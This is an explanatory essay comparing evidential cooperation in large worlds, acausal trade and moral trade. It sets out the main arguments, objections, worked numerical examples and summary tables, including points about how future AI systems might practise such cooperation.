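An evidential cooperator might use simulations without making any trades. Oesterheld considers designing an AI to find superrational cooperators in its model of the world, work out their goals and combine them. He thinks this task would be roughly as hard to specify as extracting the goals of humans. He tentatively guesses that identifying the cooperators would be easier than identifying humans, because "superrational cooperator" has a shorter definition. An AI with enough computing power could also simulate the development of various civilizations to learn what they come to value.

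An AI could simulate other civilizations, as in simulation-based trade, but use the results only to decide what would benefit cooperators in general. Its help would then not depend on what any particular civilization would do in return. If it helped only those civilizations whose simulated versions agreed to help it, it would be trading.

The boundary is harder to draw when the AI has to decide whose values to count. Under ECL, an agent can leave out those who don't cooperate superrationally, but it has to predict who they are. The AI can do this more safely by learning how a civilization reasons than by running the simulation until the civilization chooses. If the AI saw enough of these choices, it would be like the player at the post office, who already knew what the others would do.

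Paul Almond proposes another use of simulations, which Oesterheld discusses in an appendix. Almond starts from the idea that we might be living in a simulation built by another civilization. If we decide to build simulations, that is evidence that similar civilizations do too, which makes it more likely that we are in one. This gives people who dislike that prospect a reason not to build any, while those who would like to live in a kindly run simulation have a reason to build many in which the inhabitants are treated well, perhaps with protection from disasters and an afterlife. Almond suggests that a civilization without enough computing power could set up a legal or corporate framework to ensure that such simulations are built later.

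Although Almond's proposal is about simulations, it works the same way as ECL. The builders don't simulate anyone to predict their response, and the inhabitants give nothing in return. The proposal would be more like acausal trade if the builders gave an afterlife only to inhabitants who chose to run kind simulations themselves, since the builders' generosity would then depend on what they saw the inhabitants do.

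The proposal also appeals to agents who would gain little from ECL itself. Oesterheld considers the proposal mainly relevant to those who care about copies of themselves. Agents normally have to care about distant events to gain from ECL, but an egoist who might be in a simulation has a personal interest in how distant civilizations treat the people they simulate.

Oesterheld notes that our choice might hardly affect the chance that we are in a simulation. Suppose each civilization that builds simulations runs a million of them, and our decision raises the share of civilizations that build them from 10% to 11%. Simulated civilizations would outnumber unsimulated ones by about 100,000 to one at 10% and 110,000 to one at 11%, so we would almost certainly be in a simulation either way. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to avoid being in a simulation than for someone who wants to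 be treated kindly in one. If our choice is evidence about how builders treat the inhabitants, it could still change how we should expect to be treated.

### Causal decision theorists who cooperate anyway

A follower of CDT can have a reason to commit its future copies to cooperating, and Oesterheld points out that there may be very many of them. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches, each with its own near-copy of the agent. The agent can therefore commit all the copies that descend from it, including those alive in 30 years, to cooperating with one another, even though copies in different branches will never be in contact.

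Once the branches separate, the copies behave much like evidential cooperators. But each cooperates because of a past commitment, which gives it no reason to help agents outside this group of copies. Copies from nearby branches also want nearly the same things at first, so they have little to gain from compromising until their values drift apart. Oesterheld describes this as a weaker version of his argument.

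A similar limit applies when an evidentialist designs a successor. In an example from Finnveden, Alice and Bob each build an agent, and the two agents then play a game where either can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can build an agent that always defects or an updateless evidentialist. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build either, and that her choice is no evidence about his. Two updateless agents would almost certainly choose alike, so hers would cooperate, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice expects $5 from Bob's agent whatever she builds, so she does better to build the defector, which doesn't pay the $1.

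Alice could build the same cooperative agent for either of two reasons. If her decision were correlated with Bob's, she would have a reason based on ECL. If Bob's agent could see what she had built, she might also have a reason based on acausal trade, since his agent could then choose to cooperate only if hers would too.

Uncertainty about decision theory can also lead someone to ECL. Someone who thinks CDT is probably right may still give EDT some credence. William MacAskill and colleagues argue that such a person should often follow EDT, because far more is at stake if it is true. This argument, which they call the evidentialist's wager, applies the previous section's method of maximising expected choiceworthiness to decision theories instead of moral views.

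Suppose a player in the donation game has a million fellow players, a Δ of 0.001 over each, and only 1% credence in EDT. If CDT is right, cooperating costs the player $5 and brings nothing in return. If EDT is right, cooperating also brings an expected $2 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = $2,000 from the others. The player should expect to gain 0.01 × $2,000 − $5 = $15 by cooperating. With only the original nineteen others and the same Δ, the expected return would be far too small to cover the $5. Oesterheld cites an argument by Treutlein that in a sufficiently large universe, EDT and other non-causal theories dominate calculations of this kind.

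The wager assumes that a dollar matters as much under EDT as under CDT, and that people should deal with uncertainty about decision theory by averaging. It also lets a theory someone considers very unlikely determine what they do. Nguyen and Aldred are also uncomfortable with this. They accept that it would resemble Pascal's mugging for someone nearly certain of CDT, but they don't think the arguments for CDT justify that much confidence.

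A causalist who accepts the wager is hedging, like the morally uncertain agent in the previous section, but does so through evidential cooperation. Its choice is probably evidence mainly about other agents weighing the same theories, because convinced evidentialists may cooperate for different reasons and a causalist with no doubts would see no reason to cooperate.

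## How do the differences change what is feasible and what can go wrong?

Humans already take part in moral trade. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that when groups with different values compete for power, each may expect to gain more from compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. He would encourage compromise through moral tolerance, democracy, trade, social stability and global governance.

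Humans can't carry out acausal trade for now, because we don't have any distant agent's source code or nearly enough computing power to simulate a civilization. The most we could try is the kind of general argument that Critch recommends, and we would have no good way to check that anyone's help depends on it.

ECL's feasibility is harder to judge. Oesterheld recommends it to humans because it doesn't require detailed models of other agents, the requirement that leads people to discuss acausal trade mainly for superintelligent AI. A human can decide to cooperate without simulating anyone. But to achieve anything, the person must then act to promote particular values, and that may require some of the same modelling.

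Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, accepts ECL in theory and asks when it should change what a person does. For it to change the work of someone who has devoted her career to preventing suffering, there must be a fair number of agents whose decisions correlate with hers but whose values differ. She must also find out what those values are and how common each is, and know of something she could do that would serve a compromise among them better than her present work. Buhler mainly doubts that this person can find out the values, because predicting them properly would require extremely accurate simulations of how such agents come about, which probably wouldn't be worth the effort.

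If Buhler is right, ECL requires about as much computing power as acausal trade, and Oesterheld's contrast between the two largely disappears. The contrast still holds if a rough guess about distant values is good enough, and Nguyen and Aldred think it may be. Even if we can cooperate only with a narrow set of agents, their values might be typical of a much larger set that is easier to reason about, such as all evolved civilizations and their digital descendants.

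Cooperation also depends on what the partners know. Nguyen and Aldred point out that a distant superintelligence might already know everything about us. Like the player at the post office, it would then have no evidential reason to help us unless it were updateless. Humans might then be able to cooperate only with agents who know about as little as humans do.

### When influence follows values

On the model of decision-making DiGiovanni sketches, an agent should plausibly expect to correlate much more with agents who share its values than with agents who don't. Better knowledge of distant values would not solve this problem. He doubts that ECL should guide what humans and early AI systems do, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either.

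Suppose an agent can produce a gain of *b* for other values by accepting a loss of *c* to its own. Another *n* agents share its values, *n* more hold a different set of values, and all of them face the same kind of choice. Let Δ(same) be the agent's influence over each agent who shares its values, and Δ(others) its influence over each agent who doesn't.

If the agent cooperates, its values lose *c* directly. It should also expect *n*Δ(same) more of the agents who share its values to cooperate, and each of them costs those values another *c*. In return, it should expect *n*Δ(others) more of the agents with different values to cooperate, and each of them adds *b*. Cooperating is therefore better when

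*bn*Δ(others) > *c*(1 + *n*Δ(same)).

When *n* is large, the agent's own sacrifice is negligible and the condition becomes

*b*/*c* > Δ(same)/Δ(others).

Suppose *b* is 5 and *c* is 2, so *b*/*c* is 2.5. If Δ(same) is 0.6 and Δ(others) is 0.2, the ratio of influences is 3 and cooperating is a mistake. If Δ(others) is 0.3 instead, the ratio is 2 and cooperating is worthwhile. The table gives the expected effect of cooperating on the agent's own values.

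| Agents with each set of values | Δ(same) = 0.6, Δ(others) = 0.2 | Δ(same) = 0.6, Δ(others) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | −2.2 | −1.7 |
| **10** | −4 | +1 |
| **1,000** | −202 | +298 |
| **1,000,000** | −200,002 | +299,998 |

In the middle column, every additional pair of agents makes the loss bigger.

The imbalance matters less if agents can choose how much to give. Suppose each agent controls its own region, and the value it produces there for a goal grows with the square root of the resources it devotes to that goal. An agent that gives half its resources to another goal loses 29% of the value it could have produced for its own goal and produces 71% of the maximum for the other. The ratio of gain to loss is about 2.4, which is too low if the agent has three times as much influence over agents who share its values as over the rest. If it gives only a tenth, it loses about 5% and produces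 about 32%. That ratio is about 6, so the compromise is worthwhile.

However, giving a tenth, the best amount in this case, improves the outcome by only about 5%, the same as in Treutlein's model for an agent who thinks three-quarters of the others share its values. An agent could easily use up more than that working out whom to help. So where returns diminish, DiGiovanni's objection may leave compromise possible but hardly worthwhile.

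Acts that serve several sets of values at once would help more. Suppose there are three equally common sets of values, and a cooperative act produces 5 for each of the other two. With influences of 0.6 and 0.2, an agent in a large world should expect its values to gain 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 2 for every 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 they lose. If the agent had to divide the 5 between the two, it would be no better off than with a single set of other values. This somewhat supports Nguyen and Aldred's advice that humans should concentrate on acts that benefit a broad range of agents without costing their own values much. One of their examples is taking a more pluralistic view of morality than we otherwise would.

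### Common origins

Buhler regards DiGiovanni's post as a better statement of the same case, and uses an analogy with animals to explain why our decisions might mainly influence agents who share our values. When two animals look and behave alike, it is usually because they share ancestors. Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features, but much less often. Buhler likewise expects most correlated decisions to come from shared genes, experiences or design, which also shape what an agent values. Learning that another agent's choice correlates with ours would then be evidence that it wants similar things.

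Buhler thinks two agents need more than the same kind of decision theory for their choices to correlate. They must also process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, so that they reach the same beliefs about whether their choices correlate. For example, a woman might play a prisoner's dilemma after lunch against either herself as she was before lunch or a random superrational agent from somewhere in the multiverse with whom she has no common origin. Most people would bet that her choice correlates more with her earlier self's than with the other agent's.

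Buhler adds that such correlations are fragile. A person might respond differently to the same argument depending on their mood or who presents it. On an ambitious day, Buhler would look for reasons to think another agent's choice correlates with his own, but on another day he would assume it doesn't and defect.

Fragility supports the objection less than it seems to. If a change of mood can break the correlation between a person and their own earlier self, it lowers Δ(same) as well as Δ(others), and in a large world only the ratio between them matters. The argument from common origins does affect that ratio. Even if near-copies are so rare that agents with other values make up in numbers for their weaker correlation, a compromise has to benefit those agents too. If they all share one set of values, they would be giving up a great deal for a tiny minority.

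Defenders of ECL could argue that even if most agents whose choices correlate with ours share our values, the rest are typical of superrational cooperators in general, so we could guess what they want. Buhler replies that these agents' choices must still have come to correlate with ours in one of a few specific ways, and that it would be surprising if this were equally likely for agents with all kinds of values. We would also need to know how many of these agents there are compared with those who share our values. Buhler therefore assumes by default that ECL changes nothing in practice, and asks its defenders for evidence that it does.

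The starting point is open to question, because assuming that ECL changes nothing means guessing the ratio of influences. Nobody has measured that ratio, and Buhler acknowledges that his case rests on analogy and intuition. He wrote the post in June 2023 and published it in October 2025 with a warning that it might not reflect his current views.

### A commitment that any agent could make

One reply is that agents may correlate on something more general than particular acts. Nguyen and Aldred propose this idea to address a different problem, which is that distant agents have different options and may disagree about what counts as cooperating. They know of unpublished work arguing that this problem makes ECL irrelevant, but their best guess is that it doesn't, mainly because an agent could commit to doing its best, from now on, to benefit the combined values of the agents it cooperates with.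 Making the commitment would be evidence that others are making it, and each agent could carry it out in whatever way its circumstances allow.

For this to work, the commitment has to be natural enough to occur to many different agents, and they have to be able to bind themselves to it. They also have to be in fairly similar situations when they decide whether to make it.

If all this is true, the reply would also help against DiGiovanni's objection. Whether to serve only one's own values or a wider compromise is much the same question whatever those values are, so an agent's answer might be almost as good evidence about agents with other values as about those who share its own. If its influence were 0.6 on agents who share its values and 0.5 on the others, for example, cooperating in a large world would be worthwhile whenever *b* was more than 1.2 times *c*.

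A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's post calls this claim a huge crux for how common and relevant ECL is. The commenter counts it in ECL's favour but is not convinced, because sincerely intending to do something is different from making one's future self do it. Suppose someone makes the commitment today, and years later can choose an act that is much better for many other values than for their own. Choosing it gives them evidence about agents who face a comparable choice at that moment. The commenter doubts that it is also evidence about whether agents in their original position made the commitment. The person making the later choice knows that it did not follow automatically from the earlier one.

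People could try cruder ways of binding themselves, such as joining communities whose members have other values. The commenter is wary of this because people might permanently change their values over a complicated philosophical argument that they may later reject. An ideal agent could commit to changing its values back if the argument turned out to be confused, but humans can't. Whether someone chooses such a method also depends on their particular circumstances, so their choice is less likely to resemble the choices of distant agents.

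The commenter's last point brings back the original difficulty. Because the commitment is abstract, making it correlates with the decisions of many other agents, but it benefits nobody until an agent applies it to a concrete situation. An updateless agent, or an AI system that could rewrite its own code, might keep the commitment. Most humans could only resolve to try, so the reply is weakest for the agents Oesterheld recommends ECL to.

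The debate has moved little since. When DiGiovanni shared his post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss ECL, he wrote that his scepticism basically holds up but he considers other topics more important. LessWrong's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* page lists posts on the subject up to April 2026, and none has a title that presents it as a reply to him. CLR says ECL is not currently one of its research priorities, though its overview gives no reason.

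### Helping the wrong values

Even an agent with enough influence over others can waste its effort if it misjudges what they value. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability *q*, and a wrong guess benefits nobody. Similar agents will be about as accurate, so it should expect only *qb* from each additional cooperator with other values. With *b* = 5, *c* = 2 and influences of 0.6 and 0.3, cooperating in a large world is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.8. *q* would have to be even higher if a wrong guess could do harm, for instance by producing something that most cooperators detest.

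These mistakes don't average out over large numbers of agents because, as a comment on Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ notes, agents whose choices correlate will tend to have the same biases. Suppose each agent's help has a probability *q* of reaching its target. If the agents' errors were independent, about a share *q* of all the help would almost certainly reach its target. If their errors are shared, there is a chance of 1 − *q* that all of the help is wasted. The expected amount of useful help is the same, but shared errors make the outcome much riskier, and they are more likely than independent ones because ECL relies on agents who think alike.

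*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), the explainer that accompanies the FAQ, recommends reducing this risk with a policy that is good for many values at once. An agent could then benefit other cooperators without knowing who they are or what each one wants. It would need less accurate information about them, but would still have to guess which policies are broadly good.

A civilization with far more computing power might be able to research what others value instead of guessing. In *Universes can specialize*, Stein-Perlman (2026) imagines simulating other universes to find out what everyone values, then filling our own with whatever it is comparatively good at producing. If that were "diamonds", we would make diamonds for diamond-lovers everywhere and earn credit towards what we value ourselves, without a separate exchange with each partner. One commenter asked how we know that goods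 in other universes exist, and someone conceded in reply that the basic case, like ECL, depends on caring about those goods. Such simulations would address Buhler's worry about unknown values, but not DiGiovanni's about influence.

If the partners don't exist, or exist but defect, the cooperator loses *c* and has no way of finding out. Likewise, an acausal trader with a bad model of its partner could keep giving help without ever learning that it gets none in return. Broken promises, the typical failure of moral trade, usually do less damage because people like Victoria and Paul can discover them and respond.

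### Objections that affect only some of the schemes

DiGiovanni's objection applies to ECL in particular. Acausal traders don't need to reason alike, and if many suffering reducers make similar trades, each has its own partner to repay it. Moral trade doesn't depend on whose choices correlate either. Extortion is mainly a danger for agents who respond to predictions or messages, and basic ECL gives a threatener no leverage.

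Causal decision theory (CDT) rules out ECL in its usual form but doesn't affect moral trade, and it allows acausal trade when an agent might be inside its partner's simulation. But CDT has problems too. Nguyen and Aldred describe a case by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer can take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

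The seller predicted that the buyer would take at most one box, so at least one box contains $3. A causalist treats the contents as fixed, so they must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain the money. That box seems worth at least $1.50, and the causalist buys it. But a buyer finds $3 only when the seller's prediction was wrong, so the purchased box is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, which is $0.25 less than its price. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for $0.20, the causalist can foresee the loss and pays, although declining both boxes would have cost nothing. An updateless version of CDT avoids this, so the case counts against ordinary CDT but doesn't establish that EDT is right.

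The size of the world causes difficulties for ECL that don't arise in a trade between two neighbours. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain $1 by defecting, the total gain by the agent's values is infinite, and standard arithmetic gives the same total if each gains $10 by cooperating. Defecting would then be no worse than cooperating. Nguyen and Aldred reply that infinite worlds cause trouble for everyone's ethics, and that several leading proposals for comparing infinite outcomes rank the larger gain higher. They admit that at least one proposal, which counts only what an agent causes, is especially bad for ECL.

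An agent might also fear that its choice has unpredictable effects on strange agents it knows nothing about, and that these effects could outweigh any benefit of cooperating. Nguyen and Aldred answer that any such effects exist whether or not the agent practises ECL. The agent could respond by betting that the world is small, because only then would it know what to do. This would be an objection to ECL specifically, but it means choosing what to believe about the universe because the alternative is inconvenient. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with that and suspect it would lead to many other odd bets.

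### Leaving cooperation to future AI systems

Because so much is uncertain, advocates of ECL tend to leave the details to the future. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden is inclined to defer most questions about what humanity should eventually do, but he thinks it is very important that humanity come to understand the subject deeply. Nguyen and Aldred think the main task now is to make powerful AI systems willing to practise ECL, whether aligned (pursuing the values people intended) or misaligned.

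On one view, trying to build cooperative AI is already a way of cooperating. A civilization that sincerely tries has evidence that similar civilizations are trying too, and even those that fail should benefit from the ones that succeed. If we wait, we could also lose the chance to cooperate through ECL. A misaligned system might never consider ECL, the people in charge of an aligned one might not want it to, or a system with good values might reason badly about it. These risks are not a reason to act now if future people and AI systems would reach the same conclusions whatever we do.

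Nguyen and Aldred report some rough estimates of the stakes. Finnveden thinks ECL makes the case for working on AI that benefits other value systems 1.5 to 10 times stronger. Oesterheld guessed in conversation that acting on ECL benefits his values about as much as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in both his own resources and those of the agents who share his values and whom he strongly influences. Christiano put the value of an AI that follows ECL at perhaps 20% of the value of an aligned one, and later said this seemed too low. These are personal guesses, and they would need to be lower if agents mostly influence others who share their values.

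More capable AI would remove some obstacles but not others. It could learn much more about what distant agents value, and it might be able to bind its later choices. But it could also learn too much about what others have chosen and lose its influence over them. Nguyen suggests making AI systems aware of this risk early. DiGiovanni's objection probably applies to superintelligences too. An AI that could model distant agents in detail could trade with them acausally, so it would have less need for evidential cooperation, whose main advantage is that it works without such models. It would then also have to guard against extortion.

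It is also unclear what people should build. In the comments on the FAQ, one reader doubted that researchers would solve decision theory in time to trust an AI with a version that humans had specified, and preferred to make AI good at philosophy and let it work out the answer. Nguyen largely agreed, and admitted to not being excited about the existing ideas. One is to study how training affects AI systems' views on decision theory. Another is to make misaligned systems more likely to have goals with diminishing returns, which would give them more to gain from compromise. Finnveden warns that it is hard to tell which changes to misaligned AI would do more good than harm, and Nguyen and Aldred accept that work on ECL could come at the expense of work on alignment.

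These doubts count more against building ECL into an AI than against ensuring that a later system can consider it. If DiGiovanni turned out to be right, a system designed to compromise would keep doing so, whereas one that reasoned well could stop. The table compares the three schemes.

| | ECL | Acausal trade | Moral trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can humans use it now?** | They can decide to cooperate, but may not know how to help | Not with distant agents, except perhaps through general arguments | Yes |
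| **What must an agent know?** | Roughly what cooperators value, and how its influence varies with their values | How its partner would respond to its policy | What its partner wants, and whether its partner can be trusted |
| **How do agents settle on terms?** | Each works out the same compromise alone | Each infers the terms from its model of the other | They negotiate |
| **What if influence follows values?** | The gains shrink or disappear | Little changes | Nothing changes |
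| **How does it usually fail?** | Effort goes to misjudged values or absent partners, or an agent learns others' choices | The model is wrong, or a partner uses it for extortion | Someone breaks a promise, or would have done their part anyway |
| **Can an agent notice the failure?** | Almost never | Only by improving its model | Often |
| **What would more capable AI change?** | Better knowledge of values and firmer commitments, but more risk of learning too much | Could make it possible, along with extortion | Could make deals easier to check and enforce |
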